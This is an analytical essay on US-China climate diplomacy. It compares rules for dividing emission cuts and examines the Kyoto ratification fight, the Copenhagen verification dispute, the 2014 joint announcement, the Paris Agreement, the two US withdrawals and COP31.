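One possible rule divides a total cut of 10 billion tonnes among countries in proportion to their current emissions. The United States produces about 13% of the total and China 32%, so they would cut 1.3 billion and 3.2 billion tonnes. Another rule uses cumulative emissions since 1850. The United States is responsible for 24% of these and China for 15%, so the American cut would rise to 2.4 billion tonnes and the Chinese cut would fall to 1.5 billion.

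A per-person rule could divide the remaining emissions equally among everyone in the world. With 28 billion tonnes and 8.2 billion people, each person's share would be about 3.4 tonnes. The United States, with roughly 340 million people, could then emit about 1.2 billion tonnes and would have to cut 3.8 billion. China, with roughly 1.4 billion, could emit about 4.8 billion tonnes and would have to cut 7.5 billion.

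| Rule | US cut (billion tonnes) | Share of US emissions | Chinese cut (billion tonnes) | Share of Chinese emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 1.3 | 26% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Cumulative emissions | 2.4 | 48% | 1.5 | 12% |
| Equal allowance per person | 3.8 | 76% | 7.5 | 61% |

Basing cuts on cumulative rather than current emissions nearly doubles the American cut and more than halves the Chinese one. Equal allowances per person would require the largest cuts from both countries. Together they would have to cut more than the full 10 billion tonnes, because India and most African countries emit less than 3.4 tonnes per person and could increase their emissions.

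In the 1990s, China's emissions per person were below the world average, so a per-person rule that divided the world total equally would have left it room to grow. Its emissions per person are now nearly twice the average, so the same rule would require it to cut them.

### Principle or bargaining position?

A government will defend a principle that favours it whether it sincerely believes in the principle or merely finds it useful. Observers can tell which only when following the principle starts to harm the government's interests.

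India has not yet had to choose between its stated principle and its interests, since it still emits far less per person than the world average and has contributed a small share of past emissions. China's principle and interests now conflict. It has become much richer since 1992, so "respective capabilities" should now demand more of it, and equal allowances per person would require a very large cut. Chinese negotiators have nevertheless kept the status of a developing country and put most weight on past emissions, the measure that suits China best, so their position looks like bargaining.

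But the principle was more than a tactic. Other governments accepted the reasoning and put it in a treaty, which the US Senate approved in 1992. China's cumulative emissions are still below the American total. In 1997 the claim was fair, and it was also convenient for China. China's self-interest shows most clearly in the form of the exemption, which covered fast-growing and stagnant economies alike and was not set to end at any date or level of income.

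American politicians were just as selective in favouring annual emissions. Byrd dismissed the historical argument by declaring that the time for pointing fingers was over, a position that suited the United States because other countries were blaming it. In 1992, the United States had also resisted a firm target that Europe and Japan were willing to accept.

### Would Chinese commitments have won over the Senate?

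If China had accepted a binding limit at Kyoto, that would have met the Senate's demand about developing countries, and Byrd's speech suggests he could have supported such a treaty. It would also have eased the fear that factories would move to China, and so reduced the expected harm to the economy.

However, thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, and Hagel's other objections would have remained. He doubted the science, opposed emissions trading and feared UN control over American business. Coal states would still have lost mining jobs. The United States would also have needed a very deep cut, because its emissions were growing quickly and its target was measured against 1990 levels.

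Harrison and Sundstrom compared six parties to see why some ratified and others did not. They measured each target against the emissions its government projected for 2010 without new action, which shows the effort required far better than the official percentages do.

| Party | Kyoto target, relative to 1990 | Cut needed below expected 2010 emissions | Ratified by 2007? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0% | none | yes |
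| European Union (15 members) | −8% | about 3–9% | yes |
| Japan | −6% | about 12% | yes |
| Canada | −6% | 29% | yes |
| Australia | +8% | 14–29% | no |
| United States | −7% | 31% | no |

China's exemption was the same for all six, so it cannot by itself explain why four ratified and two refused. Differences in cost explain more of the split. The United States faced the deepest cut, while Russia needed none because its economy had collapsed after 1990, and it could sell its spare allowances. Germany's emissions had fallen by a large amount when East German factories closed, and Britain was replacing coal with North Sea gas. Together, Germany and Britain promised cuts larger than the whole EU commitment.

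Exempting competitors also does more harm when the required cut is deep. A 3% cut might hardly affect a steelmaker's prices even if its Chinese rival pays nothing, but a 31% cut could ruin the company. This may be why the American and Australian governments both gave competitiveness as their chief reason for refusing to ratify, while the EU accepted the same exemption.

Cost alone does not explain Canada's decision to ratify. Canada faced nearly as deep a cut as the United States and sold much of its output there, yet it ratified in December 2002, after Bush had withdrawn. Harrison and Sundstrom credit the prime minister, Jean Chrétien, who cared about the issue, was about to retire and did not need the approval of a body like the US Senate. But he could not bind his successors, who did almost nothing to meet the target, and a later government announced that Canada would not comply.

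The political scientists McLean and Stone dispute the importance of cost. They found that the terms countries won in the Kyoto bargaining did not affect whether they ratified. In their account, European governments ratified together under a common policy and offered other countries incentives, such as EU membership. Russia's ratification fits this view because it came soon after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Six cases are too few to settle the disagreement, especially because European countries had both low costs and a common policy.

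Australia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2007, days after a new government took office, although China was still exempt and Australia's own target had not changed. This shows that a government could drop the objection about China without any concession from China. But the target looked easier to meet by then, so the case does not show whether Australia ratified because of the change in government or because it expected lower costs.

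Chinese commitments were probably necessary to win over senators like Byrd, but probably not enough to win 67 votes. The treaty would still have imposed domestic costs and faced opposition from senators who wanted no treaty and industry groups that advertised against one. USA Today's *Ex-Clinton Aides Admit Kyoto Treaty Flawed* (2001) reports that Clinton's former economists conceded compliance would have cost more than they had thought, and that Bush's economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey said this helped persuade the president.

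### What the ratifiers gave up

The parties that ratified after March 2001 knew that the United States, a major competitor, would face no limit, and business groups in Canada and Japan pointed this out loudly. Ratifying anyway comes close to the costly restraint that the report set as its highest standard. European governments followed ratification with a binding limit on industry, the EU ETS.

The countries that accepted Kyoto targets gave up little. The EU needed only a small cut, and for other reasons Germany and Britain had already made much of it or expected to. Japan relied mostly on voluntary measures and on buying credits abroad, and Canada abandoned its target. These countries also feared losing business to an ally, so their example provides little evidence about restraint between states that might one day fight each other.

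### What the speeches can show about motive

Public statements are good evidence of what politicians knew and which arguments they thought would persuade listeners. Byrd plainly knew about the danger and still set conditions. Statements are much weaker evidence of motives, because senators who feared for miners, doubted the science or worried about Chinese power could all object to China's exemption and vote for the same resolution. It received 95 votes.

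The stated reasons for opposing Kyoto are easier to judge from decisions where one of them did not apply. The best American example is Bush's refusal to limit emissions from domestic power plants. There is no equally good test of whether rivalry mattered, because nobody offered the Senate a treaty that would have cost the United States little and benefited China more. Rivalry may still have influenced some votes, but cost and doubts about the science are enough to explain the Kyoto debate.

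### The principle from Paris to 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, and added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". It has no Annex I, but still gives developed countries a special role. The United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the provision that developed countries take the lead with economy-wide targets. A new binding duty might have forced Barack Obama to seek the Senate's consent.

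The old division has lasted longer in climate finance. In 2009 developed countries set a goal of providing and raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and they reached it two years late. At Baku in 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries again taking the lead. The decision encourages developing countries to contribute too, but China is not obliged to and can describe whatever it gives as voluntary. India objected that the sum was far too small.

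In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The judges treated the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as an expression of fairness that should guide how states interpret the climate treaties. They also held that a country's status as developed or developing depends on its current circumstances and can change, and that the phrase added in Paris reflects this. Critics who want China to do more can cite that passage, while poorer countries can cite the court's support for the principle.

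In 2026 China is still outside Annex I, and other governments cannot add it without its consent, regardless of its income or emissions. The United States, which spent years demanding commitments from China, now plans to leave the convention. Leaving would end its duties under that treaty, but the International Court of Justice held that states outside the climate treaties still have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate.

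## Copenhagen 2009 and the dispute over verification

After Kyoto, many governments hoped that the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 would bring the United States and China into one agreement. Close to 115 world leaders attended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), and the conference produced a three-page, non-binding text. For much of the two weeks, negotiators argued about the measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) of emissions and promised cuts, and the hardest question was whether outsiders could check China's.

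### What each side offered

The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Cao Haili, in *When China said “no”*, put this at around 4% below the 1990 level, compared with the 20% to 30% that the European Union was proposing and the 40% that developing countries wanted. Barack Obama had little room to offer more because his figure came from a climate bill that the House of Representatives had passed but the Senate had not.

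China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. That target allowed total emissions to grow. If the economy grew by 8% a year, output would more than triple by 2020, and emissions would rise by about 75% to 90% even if China kept its promise. Anyone checking the promise would need to trust two sets of Chinese figures, one for emissions and one for output.

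### What Washington wanted to check

In 2009 outsiders had little data for checking China's emissions. Rich countries sent the UN an emissions inventory every year and let foreign experts review it, while China's latest inventory covered 1994. The Los Angeles Times article *Enforcement of nations’ reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks* reported that Chinese officials promised rigorous internal accounting but refused outside scrutiny during the first week of the Copenhagen talks. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, replied that countries already accepted scrutiny from the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization.

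Senator John Kerry described the American demand for verification as an exchange of information, and said that China could do the measuring itself if it shared its methods, according to Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*. The Americans were apparently not asking to inspect Chinese factories. The same article found that neither government had clearly defined the oversight they were disputing.

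China's objection to outside verification depended on who paid for the emission cuts. At Bali in 2007, governments had agreed that developing countries would take measurable and verifiable action with money and technology from rich ones. China took this to mean that other countries could check the cuts they paid for, but not the cuts China paid for itself. It had already accepted checks on foreign-funded cuts under Kyoto, where it earned more credits than any other country from emission-cutting projects that rich countries paid for. Independent auditors visited the project sites and verified the cuts before the UN issued the credits. Since China accepted foreign inspectors when it got something in return, it is hard to believe that sovereignty alone explains its refusal.

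Washington had its own reasons for insisting on verification. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supported limits on American emissions, said that the United States felt "burned" by trading partners who had broken free trade agreements. He added that without outside verification, opponents of the climate bill could argue more easily that it would send jobs abroad. *The Copenhagen Challenge* (Lee and Johnston 2010) quotes him to show that the administration needed a concession from China to win votes at home. If this is right, the demand for verification came partly from the competitiveness concern of the Kyoto debate, because a Chinese promise that nobody could check would not reassure a senator who feared that Chinese steelmakers would undercut American ones.

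### The last three days

On 16 December the Danish hosts announced they would put forward two texts of their own. Many delegations objected, because they had spent two years drafting texts in the official working groups. A plenary due at 1 pm opened at 10 pm, and its chair could say only that the conference president was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". The next morning the president, Danish prime minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, went back to the working groups' texts.

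Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, arrived that same morning, 17 December. In her *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2009), she said the United States would work with others to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries, provided that every major economy committed to cuts and was transparent about carrying them out. The money would come from public and private sources, and she didn't say how much of it would be American. She said a refusal even to pursue transparency would be "kind of a dealbreaker". She argued that China had accepted transparency several times that year, including in a joint statement by Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, and was now backing away from it.

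The offer put pressure on China because the money was meant above all for the poorest and most vulnerable countries. If Beijing refused, Bangladesh and the Maldives would lose out and might blame China. The Chinese journalist Feng Difan (2009) wrote in *America* that the Americans had done little in Copenhagen except get off the plane, hold press conferences and pick on China. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the Canadian writer Naomi Klein called the offer blackmail.

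That evening the Danish queen gave a dinner for the leaders. Wen Jiabao, China's premier, learned there that a small group would meet afterwards to discuss a new text. According to the official account that China Daily (2009) printed, the list of invited countries included China, but nobody had told the Chinese. Wen stayed away and sent He Yafei, a deputy foreign minister.

Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that on the morning of 18 December American officials and He seemed to have settled the transparency question behind closed doors, though other people at the conference disagreed. In *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference*, delivered shortly after noon, Obama (2009) promised that a review "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty". But he warned that an agreement without one would be "empty words on a page", and he repeated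 that the $100 billion depended on the whole package.

About 25 leaders then spent the afternoon trying to finish a text, with He again in Wen's place. Someone accidentally recorded part of the meeting, and Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter used the recordings to reconstruct an hour and a half of it in the German magazine Der Spiegel in 2010. The draft included a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, which He rejected, saying, "We cannot accept it." Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, accused China of hypocrisy for expecting commitments from rich countries but making none itself. Obama told the Chinese that progress would be difficult without "mutuality", then suggested setting the targets aside to resolve elsewhere.

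He asked for a break to consult, and the meeting never resumed. Shortly before 7 pm, Obama walked into a room where Wen was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. The five leaders agreed on the wording that became the Copenhagen Accord, with no European present. Obama announced the deal at 10:30 pm and flew home before the final vote.

The other delegations first discussed the text in a plenary that opened at 3 am and lasted nearly 13 hours. Most negotiating groups supported it, but Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others did not. Because the conference works by consensus, it only "took note" of the Accord, which left the text without formal force.

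### The compromise wording

Under the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developing countries would measure, report and verify their own cuts and send the results to the UN every two years. Other countries would then take part in "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Cuts made with foreign funding would be subject to international verification.

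China thus kept verification of its own spending domestic, while the United States secured some form of outside scrutiny of the results. Obama compared this process to the World Trade Organization's reviews of its members' progress. Nobody had yet written the guidelines for it, so neither government knew how much it had conceded.

### Who was to blame

British accounts mostly blamed China. Ed Miliband, the climate secretary, said China had tried to "hijack" the Accord. Mark Lynas, a British journalist who was advising the Maldives, wrote in the Guardian that he was in the room and watched China wreck the deal. He wrote that the Chinese delegate struck out even the rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80% by 2050, and that Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, demanded to know why those countries couldn't mention their own targets.

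Lee and Johnston correctly object that Lynas was not there when Obama and the four other leaders made the final deal, but this doesn't discredit what he saw earlier. They agree that China led the effort to remove other countries' commitments, and explain it as an attempt to stop the Accord from replacing Kyoto, which placed no limits on China. They mostly blame Washington for arriving with a small target and no law behind it, then threatening to withhold aid. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) also defends China, describing a chaotic conference that kept a lead Chinese negotiator outside for three days.

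The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| China refused the goal of halving world emissions by 2050 | Recording; Cao confirms it and explains why |
| China also removed the rich countries' 80% target | Lynas as eyewitness; Lee and Johnston accept it |
| Obama proposed putting off the targets | Recording |
| The Danish hosts mishandled the process | The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's day-by-day record |
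| Nobody told China about the meeting on 17 December | Wen and Chinese state media; an Indian envoy also raised it |
| China expected Obama to take the blame for a weak deal | Lynas's inference |
| Organisers kept a lead Chinese negotiator out for three days | Prospect |

The accounts leave motives unclear, including the reason for Wen's absence. In March 2010 he told reporters that he had not received an invitation and that the reason was "still a mystery", as China Daily's *Wen battles claims of 'arrogance'* (2010) reported. That explains his absence on Thursday night, but not why he sent a deputy on Friday afternoon as well, when everyone knew about the talks. Rapp and colleagues think he was offended at being left out, while Lee and Johnston think he was angry about the aid offer. According to Cao, Western newspapers attributed his absence to the American demand for verification. All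 of these explanations may be partly right.

India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, later said that Obama had told the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives they would get no money unless China, India, Brazil and South Africa signed. Ramesh was involved in the dispute, and the evidence for this private conversation is his own account. But the threat he described closely resembles what Clinton and Obama said in public.

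A reconstruction like this can show who refused what, and in what order. It rules out the claim that China alone stripped the deal of substance, because Obama can be heard offering to postpone the targets. It can't show what would have happened if the Americans had offered a 30% cut or never mentioned transparency. The recordings also cover only part of about ten hours of talks, and German reporters chose the quotations from a meeting that went badly for their own chancellor.

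### Was verification the real obstacle?

Before the leaders arrived in Copenhagen, many negotiators thought verification was the main obstacle to a deal. The Los Angeles Times quoted a former American negotiator who called monitoring the biggest issue among the major emitters. By Friday evening, the United States and China had agreed on wording about verification, but the targets for 2050 were still dropped from the draft.

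Concern about verification can't explain China's opposition to the 2050 targets. Nobody in 2009 could have checked a goal for 2050, and the 80% cut would have fallen on other countries. Cao gives a simpler reason, using arithmetic from Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate. The world emitted 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, so halving that would leave 10.5 billion for everyone in 2050. China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005, and Lü thought that at its growth rate at the time it might eventually need all 10.5 billion, an amount it now exceeds.

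The same arithmetic may explain why China objected to a target that applied only to rich countries. Those countries emitted roughly 14 billion of the world's 21 billion tonnes in 1990. An 80% cut would bring them down to 2.8 billion, leaving 7.7 billion for China, India and every other developing country. With both the global goal and the rich countries' target written down, anyone could work out the developing world's ceiling by subtraction, even though the text set no target for China. Merkel made almost this argument in the meeting when she said that developing countries would have to cut even if rich countries emitted nothing. She was arguing for the goal, but China must have seen her point as a reason to refuse it.

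The Americans couldn't accept a binding limit either. Obama admitted at a press conference that the Accord had no legal force, and said that a binding treaty was not achievable at Copenhagen (White House, *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference*, 2009). Cao concludes that Washington was happy with a weak result because Congress was not ready for a strong one. Obama also played down the dispute over verification that had dominated the week. He said verification was not really the problem, because the new process would reveal a lot and satellites could monitor much of the rest.

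In the formal models, the threat to stop cutting emissions deters cheating only if each side can see what the other emits. But Obama told the plenary that America would keep cutting its emissions whatever happened in Copenhagen. If he meant it, better information about China could have changed American policy only by winning votes in the Senate.

American money, and probably American votes, therefore depended on verification. But ambitious targets stayed out of the Accord because of China's concern for growth and the US administration's need for support from Congress, not because of the verification dispute. Distrust made both problems worse. Neither government is on record as rejecting terms because its rival would gain more from them. French President Nicolas Sarkozy came closest to that complaint when he protested that China, which was about to become the world's biggest economic power,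 wanted no commitments.

### From Copenhagen to Article 13

Graham-Harrison and Lim reported for Reuters that China and India formally backed the Accord on 9 March 2010. Harvard Kennedy School says 140 countries supported it within a year, and credits it with replacing treaty limits with pledges that each country writes for itself.

At Cancún in December 2010, governments turned the compromise on verification into a procedure. Developing countries would report every two years, starting in 2014. Technical experts would analyse each report in consultation with the government concerned, and other countries could then ask questions. The process had to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and nobody could use it to discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate. China submitted its first report in January 2017, about two years late, with an inventory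 for 2012.

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the separate procedures for rich and poor countries with one. Every member has to submit an inventory of its emissions and information on its progress towards its pledge, and outside experts review both. Developing countries that lack the capacity can report less often or in less detail, and they decide for themselves whether they need this flexibility. The first reports were due at the end of 2024.

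The Americans had wanted outsiders to examine China's figures. Under Article 13, outside experts do so, by much the same rules that apply to rich countries. To get this, governments gave up nearly all the consequences the review might have had, which is partly why China could accept it. The experts may point out that an inventory is incomplete or a method is wrong, but they may not judge whether a pledge is adequate, and there is no penalty for missing one. A government can miss its target, report the failure honestly and still comply with Article 13.

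The United States has since become the less reliable reporter. In April 2025 it missed the deadline for the yearly inventory required by the 1992 convention, and its exit from the Paris Agreement ended its duties under Article 13.

### What outsiders can measure

Governments estimate most carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content, rather than measuring the gas as it leaves the chimney. An outsider who repeats the calculation usually has to use the same national fuel statistics, so any mistake in them carries over into every estimate.

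In 2015 China's statistics bureau published revised figures showing that the country had for years burned far more coal than it reported. The revision raised the 2012 figure by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. Much of the missing coal had gone to small companies and factories that the bureau found in a national economic census. In the same year, however, researchers led by Zhu Liu reported in Nature that the carbon content of Chinese coal, per tonne, was much lower than the standard values used to estimate emissions. Their estimate of China's 2013 emissions was about 14% lower than other leading estimates.

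Neither correction is evidence that China was cheating. The bureau found and published its own error, which a government trying to hide emissions would have had little reason to do. But the episode partly supports the American position of 2009, because it shows that honest internal accounting could be wrong by hundreds of millions of tonnes. The error matters less for China's own target, a percentage cut in emissions per unit of output, because an error that affects 2005 and 2020 by the same percentage leaves that cut unchanged.

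Satellites offer a check that doesn't depend on a government's statistics. When Obama mentioned them in Copenhagen, ordinary satellite images could show that a power station existed, but not how much carbon dioxide it released. NASA's first satellite for measuring the gas had crashed on launch in February 2009, and a replacement reached orbit only in 2014. The replacement measures how much sunlight carbon dioxide in the atmosphere absorbs, and researchers use that to calculate the gas's concentration.

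Estimating a country's emissions from the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is difficult. The air contains more than 420 parts per million of the gas, and a satellite passing over a large power station may detect only about one part per million more. Wind spreads the gas across borders, and forests and soils absorb and release huge amounts of it. Researchers have estimated the emissions of individual power stations on clear days, and in 2023 a team that included NASA scientists published estimates for more than 100 countries, with wide margins of error.

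An outsider today would almost certainly notice if China emitted twice as much as it reported. A gap of 5% would be much harder to detect, but it would amount to about 600 million tonnes a year, roughly twice what Britain emits.

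## The United States and China from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, five years after the Copenhagen summit, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national climate targets in Beijing. Relations between their countries then got much worse, with a trade war, American export controls on advanced chips and a crisis over Taiwan. This decline mostly affected climate diplomacy rather than emissions policy. American policy changed with elections, and Chinese policy changed rather little, which suggests that the rivalry did not determine what the two countries did about emissions.

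### What the presidents promised in 2014

On 12 November 2014 the United States set a target of cutting its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". The promises were worded more cautiously. In the text the Augusta Free Press printed, each country "intends to achieve" its target and will make "best efforts" to do a little better.

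In 2014, China agreed for the first time that its emissions would peak, but it set only a year for the peak, not a level. If its emissions had grown by 2% a year until 2030 and then peaked, they would have been 37% higher than in 2014, and China would still have kept its promise.

The American target required emissions to fall by 2.3% to 2.8% a year after 2020, about twice as fast as before. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* described the cuts as "achievable under existing law". This mattered because the climate bill behind Obama's Copenhagen offer had failed in the Senate, and he now planned to use regulations, which needed no vote in Congress.

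### Why China agreed

Smog is probably the best single explanation. In January 2013 Beijing's air became so bad that it caused a national outcry, and that September the government banned new coal power plants around the largest coastal cities. Coal smoke harms the people who live near it, so burning less coal benefits China whatever the United States does.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because much of what China did to clean its cities' air did not reduce carbon dioxide emissions. It fitted chimneys with filters that remove soot and sulphur but not carbon dioxide, and it moved power stations inland.

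Other changes had made the promise easier to keep. The price of solar panels had fallen by about three-quarters since 2009, and most of the panels came from Chinese factories, so a target for non-fossil energy also gave those factories customers. China's coal use was growing more slowly as its building boom slowed, and it fell slightly between 2014 and 2016, according to official figures. It then rose again, so officials in 2014 were not simply promising something that had already happened.

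China also chose its own target. At Copenhagen it had opposed targets from which anyone could calculate a limit on its growth. Now it pledged that its emissions would peak but did not specify at what level, so the pledge set no such limit.

These causes all push in the same direction, so one announcement isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. But several of them came before the deal. China already had a target of 15% non-fossil energy by 2020, up from less than 10% in 2013, so reaching 20% by 2030 required slower growth in that share than China had already planned. It had also indicated at a UN meeting that September that it would soon set a peak for its emissions, according to CleanTechnica's *Obama & China President Xi Jinping Unveil CO2 Emission Reduction Targets* (2014). Even the White House fact sheet attributed the expected early peak to China's economic reforms, its plans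 for cleaner air and Xi's energy policy. Talks with the Americans may have secured a date and a public commitment, but they probably did not change the direction of China's policy much.

### Did either country accept a cost?

Obama's main instrument was the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut emissions from power stations to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. His officials had proposed it in June 2014, five months before the announcement, so the deal with China did not produce it. They estimated that it would bring the country as a whole net benefits of $55 billion to $93 billion, mostly through better health. Coal-mining regions, however, would lose.

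According to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014), Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader from the coal state of Kentucky, called the agreement an "unrealistic plan". He complained that China would have to do nothing for 16 years while American regulations caused havoc. Obama therefore went ahead knowing that opponents expected China to gain. This comes close to costly restraint but fails the requirement that the limit bind in practice. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, and it never took effect. Emissions from American power stations still fell by about a third between 2005 and 2019, largely because cheap gas replaced coal.

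The United States missed its target, with total emissions in 2025 only about a fifth below their 2005 level. China reached roughly 20% non-fossil energy in 2024, six years early. The fact sheet had stressed how hard this would be, since China would need another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of clean generating capacity, more than all its coal plants had at the time. China built more than that because solar and wind became cheap and its industrial policy favoured them. The joint announcement looks like an exchange of commitments to do mostly what each government already wanted to do.

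It still had diplomatic value. Each president could tell critics at home that the other country was acting too, and smaller countries could no longer say that the two largest emitters were refusing to act.

### How Paris avoided the dispute

At Kyoto, governments had bargained over each other's targets, and the treaty explicitly exempted China, which any U.S. senator could attack. Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new one every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last, but the treaty does not require any country to meet its target.

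Under the Paris Agreement, negotiators no longer had to agree on a rule for dividing up the total cut in emissions. A government that feared for its steel industry could choose a target low enough to protect it. The phrase about "different national circumstances" that Paris added to the old principle of differentiated responsibilities came from the 2014 announcement. Because the targets were not binding, Obama could join without a Senate vote, relying on the 1992 convention that the Senate had already approved.

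This removed the dispute from the negotiations without resolving it. Under the Paris Agreement, an American steelmaker has no assurance about a Chinese competitor's costs, and a government that fears being undercut can promise less. The free-riding models therefore predict that Paris pledges will add little to what countries would have done anyway.

Projected warming this century under existing policies has nevertheless fallen from roughly 4°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement to 2.8°C now, according to the Reuters report *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026). Cheaper solar power and batteries would have brought some of that reduction without a treaty. But the pledges may have helped lower those prices by persuading investors that demand would last, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction is due to the agreement.

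### The first American exit

Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Much of his argument concerned China. According to the White House transcript, he said that the Chinese "can do whatever they want for 13 years", and that China could build hundreds of coal plants while America could not.

The claim about coal was wrong. The Concord Monitor (2017) pointed out that the agreement never mentions coal and doesn't give either country permission to build anything. His general complaint had more support. PolitiFact also rejected the coal claim, but it quoted researchers who considered China's goals too weak to keep warming below 2°C unless other countries made much deeper cuts.

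Competitiveness is still a strange reason for leaving an agreement that let the United States choose its own target. Trump could have announced a lower one. Some of his lawyers worried that the agreement allowed countries only to raise their targets and that environmental groups might use it in court, though many of its negotiators disagreed. No other government could have enforced the target. Trump had already ordered a review of the Clean Power Plan that March, so most of the domestic cost was set to end before he announced the exit.

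Trump also said the agreement worked "to the exclusive benefit of other countries", as Canadian Manufacturing's *Trump pulls U.S. out of Paris climate pact* reported. The withdrawal fits party politics better than the concern about relative gains his words suggest. Trump had campaigned in coal states on a promise to cancel the agreement, and leaving took nothing away from China. He offered to rejoin on terms "fair to the United States", but Climate Analytics' *President Trump's speech on intention to withdraw from the Paris Agreement* dismissed the offer because no other government wanted to renegotiate.

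China reaffirmed its climate pledges after the United States decided to leave the Paris Agreement, which suggests that it had not made them in exchange for American ones. In September 2020, during the trade war and weeks before the American exit took effect, Xi promised that China would become carbon neutral before 2060. A target forty years away is easy to promise, but Xi asked for nothing from the United States in return.

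The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in the agreement by 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle.

### Taiwan and Sunnylands

The best test of how rivalry affects climate policy came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August China responded by suspending or cancelling several kinds of cooperation with the United States, including military talks, work against drug trafficking and climate talks. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, objected that the decision would punish the whole world.

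A dispute over Taiwan stopped the two largest emitters from talking about a danger they both acknowledged, although nothing about the climate or the cost of cutting emissions had changed that week. China was acting on the warning that its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had given the year before.

The suspension of climate talks in August 2022 had little visible effect on what the two governments did at home. On 16 August, while the talks were suspended, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest package of clean energy subsidies in American history. China installed more than twice as much solar capacity in 2023 as in 2022. The two governments resumed talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, about three months after the break.

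The suspension may have done harm that is harder to see, because it left less time for agreements on matters such as methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that China had not included in its targets. Talks matter most for such agreements, since neither government can make them alone.

In November 2023, Kerry and his counterpart Xie Zhenhua agreed on a joint statement after meeting at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Both governments backed a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030. They expected emissions from their power sectors to fall meaningfully in absolute terms during the decade, and they agreed that their targets for 2035 would cover all greenhouse gases. China did not agree to stop building coal plants. The tripling goal required little extra effort from China, which was already installing renewables faster than any other country. Agreeing to cover all greenhouse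 gases was a real change in China's position, and China later kept that promise.

### The second exit and the 1992 convention

Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The White House said the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and "stifled economic growth", according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). That short statement does not mention China, which was prominent in Trump's 2017 speech.

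The United States has since given formal notice that it is leaving the 1992 convention as well. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the notice 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the convention and other bodies wasteful and a threat to American sovereignty.

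Jean Galbraith, a law professor, thinks a later president could rejoin the UN climate convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote, according to an article posted by Rutgers University. If she is right, American membership could keep changing with the party in power, and other governments would have to discount American presidents' promises.

Most other countries have stayed in the Paris Agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) points out that even Argentina, whose president Javier Milei is close to Trump, remained. If threats had held the treaty together, other members should have started leaving once its second-largest emitter did. The agreement probably survived because it requires so little of its members that leaving would save them little.

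The American exit worsened the climate outlook. Trump abandoned Biden's pledge to cut emissions by 61% to 66% by 2035. A UN report now projects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their remaining pledges, 0.3°C more than was projected a year earlier, according to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026).

### The failure at Antalya

The yearly UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall decision. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C and called for faster development of carbon removal. It also called for tripling the money that helps poorer countries adapt, without specifying the starting amount. It did not mention fossil fuels by name.

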